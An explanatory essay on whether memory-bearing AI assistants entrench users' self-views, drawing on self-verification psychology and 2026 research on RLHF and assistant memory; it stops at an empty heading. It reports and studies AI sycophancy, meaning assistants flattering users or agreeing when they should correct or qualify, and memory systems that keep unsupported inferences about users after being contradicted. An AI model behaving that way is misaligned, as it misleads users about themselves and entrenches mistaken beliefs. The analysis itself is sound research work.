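# Personal AI Agents and the Wish to Have One's Self-Image Confirmed

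## What does it mean for an assistant to confirm someone's self-image?

Personal AI agents are programs that answer a user's questions, carry out tasks, and keep information about the user between conversations. People describe themselves to these programs when they ask for help judging their writing, planning their weeks and talking through their worries. Social theorists have held for more than a century that people learn what they are like from how others treat them. Psychologists later added that people also steer others into confirming what they already believe about themselves. An assistant that remembers how someone describes themselves and tends to agree could become another source of such confirmation.

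### Beliefs about the self

The self-concept is the whole set of beliefs a person holds about what they are like. A single belief within it, such as "I am disorganised" or "I am good with children", is a self-view. Self-views differ in breadth. *Self and Identity* (Swann and Bosson, 2010) gives "I am a world-class guitarist" as a narrow one and "I lack common sense" as one of middling breadth. The broadest is self-esteem, a person's overall sense of their own worth, expressed in remarks like "I like myself". People can judge themselves differently at different levels. A surgeon, for example, may think well of herself in general and still believe that she can't cook.

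People also hold some self-views with more certainty than others. A man who has sung flat in front of his family for thirty years is sure that he can't sing, but three weeks into his first job as a manager, he can only guess whether he is any good at it. People look for feedback that fits the self-views they are sure of and resist feedback that challenges them. According to Swann and Bosson, resisting may make them even more certain.

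Ruth and Colin are invented examples. Ruth writes short stories in the evenings and believes she is an exceptional writer. Her stories are competent and better than most amateurs', but a dozen magazines have turned them down. Colin believes he never finishes anything, although he completed nine of the fourteen projects he began last year. Both are certain, but Ruth overrates herself by a fair margin and Colin underrates himself by a fair margin. Neither belief determines the person's self-esteem, so Colin may still be quite fond of himself.

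### Three motives

Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself, and be seen, more favourably. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, trace the idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1937. A familiar sign of it is crediting one's successes to ability and blaming one's failures on circumstances.

Self-verification is the motive to have others confirm one's firmly held self-views, whether those views are positive or negative. Ruth's wish for this is easier to understand than Colin's. Ashokkumar and Swann argue in *The Saboteur Within* that people want this confirmation because self-views are useful whatever their content. They let a person predict how others will behave and know how to act in return. Their example is a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks whose memory loss was so severe that he forgot who he was. He did not know how to act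 towards people and could not keep up relationships with them. A harsh self-view guards against this just as well as a kind one, so praise that contradicts it can be unsettling.

Self-assessment is the motive to find out what is true about oneself. Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011), in *Quantifying self-motives*, describe people acting on this motive as choosing a hard task that yields accurate information over an easy one that yields only pleasant information. According to Strube and Roemmele, in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, the self-assessment view holds that people want accurate information whatever it does to their self-esteem, whereas the self-enhancement view holds that they want it only if it also reflects well on them. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, labelled the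 self-knowledge sought through self-enhancement, self-verification and self-assessment as favourable, highly certain and accurate, respectively.

For the first two motives, the predictions depend on the self-view a person starts from.

| | Favourable feedback | Unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive self-view** (Ruth on her writing) | Self-enhancement: welcome. Self-verification: welcome. | Self-enhancement: unwelcome. Self-verification: unwelcome. |
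| **Negative self-view** (Colin on finishing things) | Self-enhancement: welcome. Self-verification: unwelcome. | Self-enhancement: unwelcome. Self-verification: welcome. |

In Ruth's row, both motives favor the same feedback, so if she is delighted when someone calls her story brilliant, we can't tell whether she wanted praise or wanted to be right about herself. The motives conflict in Colin's row, which is why psychologists need people with negative self-views to tell the motives apart. Such people are a minority, as Gregg and colleagues point out, so for most people most of the time the two motives favor the same feedback.

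The table simplifies in two ways. First, feedback has to concern the self-view in question, so telling Colin that he is kind neither confirms nor contradicts his belief about finishing things. Second, self-verification depends on how closely feedback matches the belief, so praise can overshoot even a positive self-view. Someone who thinks she is a decent cook may squirm at being called a genius. The table leaves out self-assessment because a person who wants the truth cares how informative the feedback is, not whether it is positive or negative. Experiments have to test how strong each motive is, and when.

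### Assistants, memory and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to produce a base model. They then train it further to respond helpfully to requests, a stage called post-training. The resulting model, used through a chat window, is an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

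An ordinary conversation leaves the model itself unchanged. Memory comes from the software around the model, which saves notes or summaries and gives them to the model the next time the user writes. A memory-bearing assistant is one that stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations, and the condensed description it stores is the user profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many assistants now on the market put such a profile, or earlier conversations, before the user's current question in the model's input. If Colin grumbles in March that he never finishes anything, and the software saves "struggles to complete projects", the model may be given that line in November, when he asks whether he should sign up for an evening course. By then the line reads like a fact about Colin, although it began as his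 opinion.

Besides answering questions, a personal agent can read and send mail, move appointments, and open and edit files. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes how people who build their own AI companions choose how much the companion keeps in memory, and when and how far it can act unprompted. These powers could expose a mistaken self-view or help preserve it. An agent with access to Colin's files could count his finished projects, which a chatbot relying on his word cannot do. It could also act on his belief without voicing it, for instance by padding every deadline or quietly turning down an invitation to lead something. Colin would then have fewer chances to find out that he was wrong.

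### Why training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. If Ruth says her dialogue is good, and it is, an assistant can agree without being sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, including when an assistant validates a person's self-assessment that it should correct or qualify. Agreeing with Colin that he never finishes anything is sycophantic by this standard, even though it isn't flattering.

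The usual explanation for why assistants agree with users starts with post-training. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Then they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and the assistant will agree more.

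Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the developers push towards high reward. Suppose that a model, asked by Ruth whether her story is exceptional, says yes half the time and gives a franker answer the other half. Suppose also that a yes earns one point more reward and that β is 1. The odds of a yes then rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model now says yes roughly 73 per cent of the time. Had it said yes only 2 per cent of the time to begin with, the same push would have brought it to about 5 per cent. Training amplifies a leaning most where the model was undecided. With gentle training, Shapira and colleagues show, sycophancy goes up if agreeing with a false belief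 earns more reward on average than correcting it.

Whether people reward agreement is less clear than this story suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In the one with the biggest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. In the one with the smallest effect, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Only one collection had enough unsupported claims by people about themselves to analyse, and there people leaned towards the less validating answer, by 7.7 points. That is somewhat reassuring, but people comparing answers for a research project may not want what Ruth wants when she tells her own story.

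AI raters are a possible source as well as human ones, since developers often have another model score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness, and the resulting criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values, with one version favouring each value and another favouring its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the value and 36.9 per cent when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause trouble, and values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment is therefore evidence that such criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, but it does not show how often they do.

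Some of the tendency predates post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to finished assistant, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already shifted towards an answer that someone had suggested in the question, and shifted further when that person was a professor. When a user objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base did. These questions had right answers and didn't involve anyone's self-image, but Ruth can create similar situations by announcing that she is an exceptional writer before she pastes in the story, or by asking for an honest opinion and then objecting to it.

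### Four things an assistant can do with a self-view

Suppose Colin writes, "I never finish anything." An assistant can flatter him by saying he is one of the most disciplined people it has come across. It can confirm his belief by saying that this fits what he has told it before and suggesting a smaller plan. It can test the belief by going through last year's projects with him and counting how many he finished. Or it can help him change the belief, perhaps by asking what the finished projects had in common and reminding him of the answer when he next starts something.

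These four responses correspond fairly well to motives. Flattery serves self-enhancement, confirmation serves self-verification, and testing serves self-assessment. Help with change is closest to self-improvement, a fourth motive that Gregg and colleagues list, which is the desire to make oneself better. This last match is loose because changing a mistaken belief about oneself is different from acquiring a skill, and Colin may only need to change a belief.

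Telling Ruth "This is exceptional" both flatters her and confirms her self-image. With Colin, flattery and confirmation are opposites, and an assistant built to please him has no obvious way to tell which he would like. Testing a self-image differs from both because its outcome is open. For instance, a count of Colin's projects might have shown that he was right.

Helping someone change is easy to confuse with flattering them, since both may involve saying something nicer than the person said. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) concerns AI tools for cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which a person looks for a more constructive way to see a distressing thought. A sycophantic tool would go along with the user's negative thoughts, but users responded to alternatives that fitted their values and felt attainable. "You are superbly disciplined" would fail that test for Colin, while "You finish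 most things that have a deadline" might pass, if it is true. Ashokkumar and Swann similarly suggest acknowledging part of how people with low self-esteem see themselves while drawing attention to what is good, so that they don't feel misunderstood.

### What would count as entrenchment

*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) reports on interviews about AI companions. One participant had become more confident since opening up to an AI, but could not say whether this came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through psychological difficulties. The participant had no way of knowing, because no one can live through the same months both with and without the assistant.

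Entrenchment has the same problem. A self-view is entrenched when it has become less responsive to evidence than it would have been without the assistant. Merely staying the same does not make it entrenched, since firmly held self-views tend to do that anyway, and neither does changing. If Ruth's already high opinion of her writing rises after a month of the assistant's compliments, the assistant has inflated it, but that doesn't show whether she has also become harder to persuade.

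To measure entrenchment, researchers would randomly assign people to use an assistant with memory or to go without one. After some months, everyone would rate the self-view from 0 to 100, see the same solid evidence against it, and rate it again. Suppose people like Colin in both groups start at 15 on "I finish what I start". After they see a record of their completed projects, those without the assistant move up by 20 points on average, and those with it by 8. The entrenchment is the difference, 12 points. If the assistant's users moved up more than the others, the figure would be negative, meaning the assistant had loosened the belief. Researchers would also ask people how certain they are, because certainty can grow while the rating stays the same.

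*Tailored to you* (2026) used a similar design. Participants talked for five days with either an AI model that drew on summaries of earlier conversations or a control model that did not. The two groups did not differ in how much they disclosed about themselves, one of the outcomes measured. A new study could replace that outcome with ratings of a self-view before and after contrary evidence, though five days is a short time to test a belief that someone has held since school.

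The choice of comparison group determines which effect a study measures. Comparing an assistant that has memory with the same assistant without it isolates the effect of memory. Comparing it with no assistant measures the whole effect, including any effect of Ruth asking the assistant instead of friends, editors and colleagues. Giving everyone the same evidence also has a drawback, because in ordinary life people choose much of what they hear about themselves. Psychologists use the term "feedback seeking" for choosing whom to ask, what to ask and which answers to read in order to learn how one is seen. Ruth might respond to a blunt editor exactly as she would have done before, but stop sending him stories. An experiment that gave her the editor's letter would miss that change, so researchers would also need to record whose opinions she sought.

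## Do people prefer praise or feedback that matches how they already see themselves?

Colin believes he never finishes anything, so praise would contradict his view of himself. Only experiments can show whether people like him seek praise or confirmation, and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. William Swann of the University of Texas at Austin devised self-verification theory and helped produce much of the evidence for it, which matters when weighing the combined results.

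### Why good news can be unwelcome

In *The self and identity negotiation*, Swann (2005) recalls coming to the subject as a graduate student, through experiments in which one person's expectations about another came true because the first person acted on them. But some people resisted what was expected of them. They seemed to be defending a view of themselves, and Swann wanted to know why anyone would defend an unflattering one.

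Swann's explanation begins in childhood. Children learn what they are like from how others respond to them, and a child whom adults treat badly may decide that he is worth little. The more often this happens, the surer he becomes. He comes to rely on the belief in dealing with other people, so a compliment that contradicts it also suggests that he doesn't know himself. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) adds the practical worry that people who think too well of someone may expect too much of him.

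Suppose Colin thinks of himself as undependable, and a new manager calls him the most dependable person on the team. On this account, the praise makes him uncomfortable because it leaves him less sure how to judge his own record and because he expects to disappoint her. Ashokkumar and Swann cite experiments from 2005 in which people with low self-esteem reported feeling anxious after a success, apparently because it surprised them.

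In the last and boldest step of his argument, Swann claims that someone who values a stable self-view will often choose a critic over an admirer, rather than simply dismiss the admirer's compliments.

### Choosing between an admirer and a critic

In 1992 Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler let people choose which of two evaluators to meet, one who had appraised them favourably or one who had appraised them unfavourably. Participants spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they decided. People with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, and people with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one.

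The recordings suggest how people with negative self-views came to choose the critic. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, they liked the praise at first and then grew wary of it. One participant liked the favourable evaluation but wasn't sure it was correct, and remarked that the critic "seems to know more about me". Swann stresses that these people felt torn and didn't enjoy the criticism, so they were not masochists. People can be wrong about why they choose things, so the remarks are weaker evidence than the choices. Still, the remarks are some evidence against the idea that participants picked the critic in the hope of feeling good.

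A choice between two strangers is also unusual, because in ordinary life people can steer the conversation towards what they are good at. Swann and colleagues allowed for this in their 1989 experiments. They first asked 486 students to rate themselves on five attributes, such as sports and social skills. Even among those with very low self-esteem, 80 per cent rated themselves above average on at least one attribute. Among those with very high self-esteem, 65 per cent rated themselves below average on at least one.

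In the first experiment, 43 women answered questions for what they believed was a computer program that analysed personalities. They then said which parts of the analysis they wanted to read. The main results come from the 20 women who saw themselves as clearly good at one thing and clearly bad at another. Half of them ranked their best attribute first, and only 5 per cent ranked their worst attribute first. But each woman also had to pick two questions about her worst attribute from a list of six, half designed to bring out strengths and half to bring out weaknesses. On average, she picked 1.25 questions about weaknesses and 0.75 about strengths. Self-esteem made no difference to these choices.

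In a later experiment in the series, which used real people, 26 students met three others and then read evaluations that the researchers had made up. About 85 per cent preferred someone who praised their best attribute to someone who criticised their worst. When choosing between someone who praised their worst attribute and someone who criticised it, 16 of the 26 (62 per cent) chose the critic, a result just short of statistical significance. The overall pattern is still believable. People would rather hear about their strengths, but when the subject is a weakness, many want the other person to see it too.

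Swann and colleagues argue that participants were not only trying to improve themselves, because people seek confirmation most for the self-views they are surest of, and someone trying to reduce uncertainty should ask about traits they are unsure of. People also ask for confirming feedback when no meeting will follow, so they can't just be avoiding people who seem unperceptive. Self-assessment, the wish to know the truth, is harder to rule out. Colin thinks the harsh verdict is the true one, so he might choose the critic because he wants an accurate answer.

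### How strong is each motive?

Kwang and Swann tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. They needed a way to measure both motives in the same data. Let P be how much more people with positive self-views like favourable feedback than unfavourable feedback, and let N be the same figure for people with negative self-views. Then, with equal numbers in the two groups,

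self-enhancement = (P + N) ÷ 2

self-verification = P − N.

Statisticians call the average preference for praise across everyone a main effect, and the degree to which that preference depends on a person's initial self-view an interaction.

Suppose P is 4 points and N is 1 point. Self-enhancement is then 2.5 and self-verification is 3, so both motives are present. Because N is positive, people with negative self-views still prefer praise here, but less strongly than other people do. They prefer criticism only when N is below zero, as in the 1992 experiment. Many results that support self-verification show only a weaker preference for praise.

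Kwang and Swann converted every result to a correlation, r, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the largest possible effect. An r of .30 accounts for about 9 per cent of the differences between people's responses. "Thoughts" in the table includes how accurate people thought the feedback was and whether they credited it to themselves. "Relationship quality" covers intimacy, satisfaction, and whether couples stayed together.

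| Response | Studies | Participants | Self-enhancement (r) | Self-verification (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback | 38 | 3,974 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 4,112 | .29 | .13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 1,624 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | .05 | .19 |

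The review also covered how people behave towards someone who misjudges them, but only one study, with 24 participants, met its criteria. The effect sizes were .00 for self-enhancement and .47 for self-verification.

Emotionally, people mostly favored praise, but in their thinking they more often favored feedback that matched how they already saw themselves. When people judged how accurate feedback was, though, the two effects were almost equal, at .31 for self-enhancement and .33 for self-verification. Self-verification had a clearer lead in how people explained events, such as whether they blamed a failure on themselves or on bad luck (.27 against .14).

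Kwang and Swann report that self-verification was significantly stronger than self-enhancement for feedback seeking. Their test treats each of the 1,624 participants as a separate piece of evidence about the gap between the motives. But the gap varied a great deal from study to study, and if each of the 19 studies counts once, the standard error is about .06, twice the gap of .03. The result for feedback seeking is therefore better described as no clear difference. By the same method, self-enhancement's lead for feelings is about three times its standard error and looks reliable.

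In feedback seeking, the results depended on how researchers asked the question. Self-verification was stronger than self-enhancement (.32 vs. .18) when people had to choose which feedback to see, but weaker (.27 vs. .41) when they rated how much they would like to see each piece.

### Which studies the meta-analysis left out

Kwang and Swann excluded ten studies of feedback seeking because the researchers had not measured self-views, and dozens of studies of other responses because the papers reported too few statistics. They excluded others for design flaws. Some had recruited only people with negative self-views. Others had given feedback that did not match the belief they measured, such as measuring beliefs about social skill and then giving a test of spatial ability. Two had statistically controlled for people's expectations of success, even though self-views probably affect reactions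 through those expectations.

These reasons are sensible, but a couple of the exclusions matter a good deal. In a 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher with 50 people, the critical evaluator also seemed likely to reject them. Participants with negative self-views avoided that evaluator, giving a self-verification effect of −.62. Kwang and Swann left the experiment out because rejection cuts off any further confirmation. Including it would lower the self-verification effect for feedback seeking from .25 to roughly .22 and raise the self-enhancement effect from .22 to roughly .23.

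The result in the last row of the table is even more fragile. The analysis excludes a study of marital satisfaction with 265 participants and a self-enhancement effect of .65, because the study measured how people thought their partners saw them, not how their partners actually did. Including it makes the effects of the two motives nearly equal, at about .19 and .18. Kwang and Swann also decided which relationships carried a high risk of rejection. Without that division, the 15 relationship results together show a larger effect for self-enhancement (roughly .22) than for self-verification (roughly .12).

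### The case for self-enhancement

Other psychologists hold that self-enhancement usually overrides competing motives. Kwang and Swann attribute this view to Sedikides and Gregg, who in 2008 described self-enhancement as a "cornerstone" of psychological activity. Much evidence supports it. People predict better futures for themselves than for the average person, believe they are less biased than others, and feel better after praise than after criticism.

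Reviewers most often cited Sedikides's 1993 paper as proof that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. Kwang and Swann object that five of its six studies never measured what participants already thought of themselves, and they quote Sedikides acknowledging that an adequate test of self-verification would require this. In the remaining study, with 120 people, the self-enhancement effect was .50 and the self-verification effect was .46, a small difference that gives little support to the claim that either motive dominates.

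Their broader objection is that about 70 per cent of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so when most participants choose praise they may, like Ruth, be seeking confirmation. This weakens much of the older evidence for self-enhancement, but because the results are ambiguous, they don't favour self-verification either.

The meta-analysts are also advocates of one side, and Swann is an author of 10 of the 19 studies of feedback seeking. Averaging his studies and the others separately, with larger studies counting for more, gives a self-verification effect of about .23 in his and .26 in the others, so that effect evidently doesn't depend on one laboratory. The self-enhancement effect, however, is about .05 in Swann's studies and .37 in the others. Part of this difference probably comes from method, since the other researchers more often asked for ratings, which tend to favour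 praise. Even so, the two motives come out nearly equal overall in large part because Swann and his co-authors found so little self-enhancement.

Swann wrote in 2005 that more than a dozen replications in different laboratories had left little doubt that people with negative self-views seek negative feedback. He is an author of four of the five papers he cites for this. Independent results are mixed. Robinson and Smith-Lovin found a self-verification effect of .50 among 78 people choosing an evaluator. But in *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*, Rudich and Sedikides found that people with high self-esteem chose a rejecting evaluator more often than people with low self-esteem did. Kwang and Swann record that experiment, which had 148 participants, as showing zero effect for both self-verification and self-enhancement.

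### Evidence from India and Taiwan

Nearly all of this work used Western participants, and some psychologists doubt that self-enhancement is as strong in East Asia. Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, again including Swann, tested both motives in Asia in *Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (2013).

They first recruited 108 Americans and 108 Indians online. Participants rated their own social skills, then imagined that acquaintances, employers and friends had each written a favourable and an unfavourable description of them. In both countries, people who thought they were socially skilled rated the favourable descriptions as more accurate, and people who thought they were awkward rated the unfavourable ones as more accurate. This effect was much larger among the Americans. The Indians, unlike the Americans, also leaned towards the favourable descriptions overall.

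The second experiment used 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students with especially high or low opinions of their social skills. This time they believed that other students had really evaluated them, and the Taiwanese took part in Mandarin. The size of the self-verification effect did not differ noticeably between the two countries, but participants responded far more favourably to praise than in the first experiment. When they rated how well each evaluator understood them on an 11-point scale, the favourable evaluator averaged 7.0 and the unfavourable one 3.2. Even Americans with negative self-views thought the favourable evaluator understood them better. This was the milder kind of self-verification, in which people with negative self-views find praise less convincing than others do but still prefer it to criticism.

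Seih and colleagues conclude that self-verification is common to all the cultures they studied, but their measure is a weak test of motive. A shy man who calls a description of a shy man accurate may only be reporting what he believes, without wanting anyone to confirm it. Experiments that ask people to choose an evaluator come closer to measuring what they want, but Seih and colleagues didn't offer that choice.

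### When each motive wins

People seem to need time to think before they turn down praise. They can tell quickly that a remark is kind, but checking it against what they believe about themselves takes longer. In 1990 Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert asked people to choose an evaluator while they were either hurried or rehearsing a phone number. Hixon and Swann (1993) report that these distracted participants chose favourable evaluators, even ones who thought better of them than they did themselves, while undistracted participants chose evaluators who agreed with them. Swann (1997) is a little more cautious, saying that people with negative self-views were less inclined to self-verify under these conditions. The experiment also helps to show that self-views affect the choice. If people with low opinions of themselves just had different tastes in company, rehearsing a phone number shouldn't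 have changed whom they picked.

How sure people are of their self-view also matters. In a 1984 experiment that Swann describes, interviewers expected people who saw themselves as introverts to be extraverts, and vice versa. They then asked leading questions, such as whether the person liked lively parties. People who were unsure of their self-view tended to answer as a confident interviewer expected. People who were sure of it resisted, and the interviewers came round to their view. In the 1989 study with the supposed computer analysis, 29 per cent of the women rated even their worst attribute above average. When Swann and colleagues included everyone, the preference for unfavourable feedback about the worst attribute disappeared. Mild self-doubt doesn't seem to be enough to make criticism attractive.

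The risk of rejection can reverse the result. In 1994, Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon asked married and dating couples to rate themselves and their partners on qualities such as intelligence, and then to rate the relationship. According to Kwang and Swann's figures, intimacy among the 165 married participants was unrelated to how favourably their partners saw them (r = .00), but was higher when partners saw them as they saw themselves (r = .30). Among the 179 dating participants, intimacy was higher when partners saw them favourably (r = .19) and unrelated to whether partners shared their view of themselves (r = .00). Criticism from someone you have been seeing for two months may mean that they are about to leave, while the same criticism from a spouse of ten years may only mean that they know you. Even in marriage there is a limit, because a spouse who agrees that you are cold and unloving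 also gives you reason to worry about the marriage.

Married people were not randomly assigned to marry, and they differ from dating people in many ways besides security, including how well their partners know them. Swann describes a study that followed the earnings of 7,758 students from 1994 to 1999. After about two years in a job, people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their pay was rising, while people with low self-esteem were more likely to leave. Swann suggests that by then the people with low self-esteem felt their employer should have known better than to pay them so much. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how able people thought they were, though self-rated ability is only a rough guide to job performance.

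These findings could imply opposite preferences for feedback from an assistant. Colin has less reason to fear a chatbot's criticism, because it can't leave him or evict him. But he may also find its praise easier to accept if he thinks it barely knows him, though a memory of past conversations could change that. In the 1989 experiment, students did request unfavourable feedback from the computer, but the group was small and used it for only one laboratory session.

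Whether people seem to prefer praise or feedback that matches their self-image also depends on what researchers measure. When asked how they feel, people with negative self-views generally say that praise is nicer. Brown, who studies self-esteem and emotion, reports that negative feedback distresses people with high self-esteem less than people with low self-esteem. If feelings followed self-verification, we would expect it to distress people with high self-esteem more, because it contradicts what they believe about themselves.

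In *Consistency Over Flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) suspected that people either misreport such feelings or don't notice them. They recruited 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard for a mock job interview. Each student gave a speech to two interviewers who were in on the experiment. Thirty seconds in, the interviewers began to either smile and nod or frown and shake their heads, and a minute later they interrupted to praise or criticise the speech. Afterwards, students who had heard criticism reported feeling worse than those who had heard praise, regardless of their self-esteem.

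But during the questions that followed, blood pressure among students who had heard criticism rose more in those with higher self-esteem. Students with low self-esteem had slightly higher blood pressure after praise than after criticism, though that difference could have been due to chance. The Harvard students then made collages, which six artists rated for creativity. Those with low self-esteem got higher ratings after criticism than after praise.

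The data are less dramatic than Ashokkumar and Swann's later summary of the experiment, which said that praise "threatened" people with negative self-views and that criticism galvanised them. For example, students with high self-esteem showed clear signs of displeasure in their faces and posture when criticised, but the responses of those with low self-esteem did not differ reliably between praise and criticism. Ayduk and colleagues also acknowledge that blood pressure responds to what people think as well as to what they feel. And self-esteem was "low" only relative to other students. A student well below the average for either university still scored around 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, so few of the people in these interviews can have thought very badly of themselves.

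## Does remembering a user make an assistant more likely to confirm their self-image?

An assistant that remembers past conversations can confirm Colin's belief that he never finishes anything, even if he hasn't mentioned it in the current one. This depends on what the software saved from his remarks and how the model uses it. Researchers measured both in 2026, mostly with invented users.

### From a remark to a stored trait

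Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe how a typical memory system works. Software extracts information from past conversations, stores it, retrieves whatever seems relevant to a new question, and adds that to the model's input. Slightly simplified,

memory = Extract(past conversations)

notes = Retrieve(question, memory)

answer = Generate(question, notes).

The past conversations appear only in the first line, so anything the software leaves out at that point can't affect a later answer.

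Suppose Colin writes to his assistant, "I've given up on the bookcase. I never finish anything." The assistant goes through last year's projects with him and finds that he finished nine of the fourteen. Colin replies that those nine were the easy ones.

In the extraction step, a language model reads the exchange and writes down what seems worth keeping. According to Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, ChatGPT does this by sending a sentence about the user to a tool called bio, which saves it. From Colin's evening it might save "User has abandoned his bookcase" and "User struggles to complete projects", without mentioning the nine finished projects.

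Some systems store such sentences as a plain list, while others sort them. *PGMem* (2026) describes a research design that stores episodes, states and traits separately. Colin's bookcase would be an episode, his discouragement that evening a state, and his trouble with finishing things a trait. When the system extracts a new trait, a model compares it with recent episodes and states and with the previous trait. The answering model can also receive a list of "challenged" traits. Colin's finished projects could then count against the trait if the system had stored them, whereas a plain list would not link them to it.

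In November, Colin asks whether he should sign up for an evening course in Italian. To answer, some systems retrieve every note they have about him. Others convert the question and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieve the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. The note "Struggles to complete projects" is fairly close to a question about starting a course, but "Put up the garden fence" isn't, even though it is evidence that he finishes things. This kind of search may therefore find the general judgment about Colin and miss the specific facts that contradict it.

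Finally, the software places the notes before Colin's question, often as bullet points, and the model generates an answer from the whole text. It might recommend a short taster course on the grounds that he has trouble finishing things. The note doesn't show that Colin was the only source for that claim.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give the model a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, without searching for relevant ones. ChatGPT could save a memory after any message, whereas Claude extracted memories at the end of a session. Some assistants also draw on other records. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions Gemini's access to a user's web searches and Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram activity. These accounts rely on material from 2025,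 including hidden instructions that outsiders extracted from the products. Companies disclose few details, and the versions sold in late 2026 may work differently.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

To study real memories, Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their own records under European data protection law and donated them. The records of 65 users contained memories, 2,050 in all. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one message in eleven led to one.

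Only 84 of the entries, or 4 per cent, followed a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it labelled about 52 per cent as containing psychological information. Nearly three quarters of these psychological entries recorded desires, including preferences and goals, rather than anything about the self-concept. Another 11 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all entries, recorded beliefs, a category that covers beliefs about oneself along with values and views of the world. Other entries imply a self-view without quite stating one, such as an entry recording a user's "fear of failure" over career decisions and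 another saying that a user wanted to improve their self-regulation. Self-views are evidently a small part of what ChatGPT keeps, but one is enough to matter if the model sees it in every conversation.

Goals and intentions also far outnumbered passing feelings, which fits OpenAI's policy of keeping lasting details. So "I never finish anything" is probably more likely to be saved than "I'm fed up tonight", although Colin may have meant much the same by both.

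The entries were mostly faithful to what people had said. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weaker cases, someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. Dash and colleagues also describe 84 per cent of the memories as directly grounded in users' words, but that figure is less informative because it is based on how many of an entry's words appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories.

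Both checks test whether the entry matches what the user said, not whether it is true of the user. "Struggles to complete projects" would score well because Colin said almost exactly that, but an accurate record of his words would still contain his mistake.

### Traits that nobody mentioned

Models can also add traits that the facts about a person don't support. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for the person or describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 resulting claims, separating those the facts stated or reasonably implied from stereotypes and fabrications. Stereotypes and fabrications together made up between 35 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 49 per cent (Qwen3-8B) of each model's claims.

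The tasks partly explain these high rates. Three facts about a stranger's job and hobbies aren't enough to describe their flat, and 58 per cent of claims in that task went beyond the evidence, compared with 27 per cent in the birthday present task. The models were much better at separating evidence from guesswork when that was the task. When the researchers asked only what could be inferred about the person, with evidence, every model's error rate was below 5 per cent. The task closest to describing someone's character was identifying what stressed them most, and about 40 per cent of claims in that task were unsupported.

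These claims appear in answers, and the software need not store them. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues tested storage by having each model update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the last. The five models whose memories grew fastest dropped at most 5 per cent of their attributes from one round to the next. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user had contradicted it. For instance, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that inference after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

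The pilot is weak evidence about commercial products because it covered only two people and its instructions told the models to retain earlier attributes. But the instructions can't fully explain the retention, since two smaller models given the same instructions discarded 70 to 82 per cent of their attributes each round. If commercial memories behave like GPT-5.5's, an assistant could confirm things that a user never claimed. For example, Ruth might mention sending her stories to magazines, and the model might note that she is a published author.

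### Real users with stored profiles

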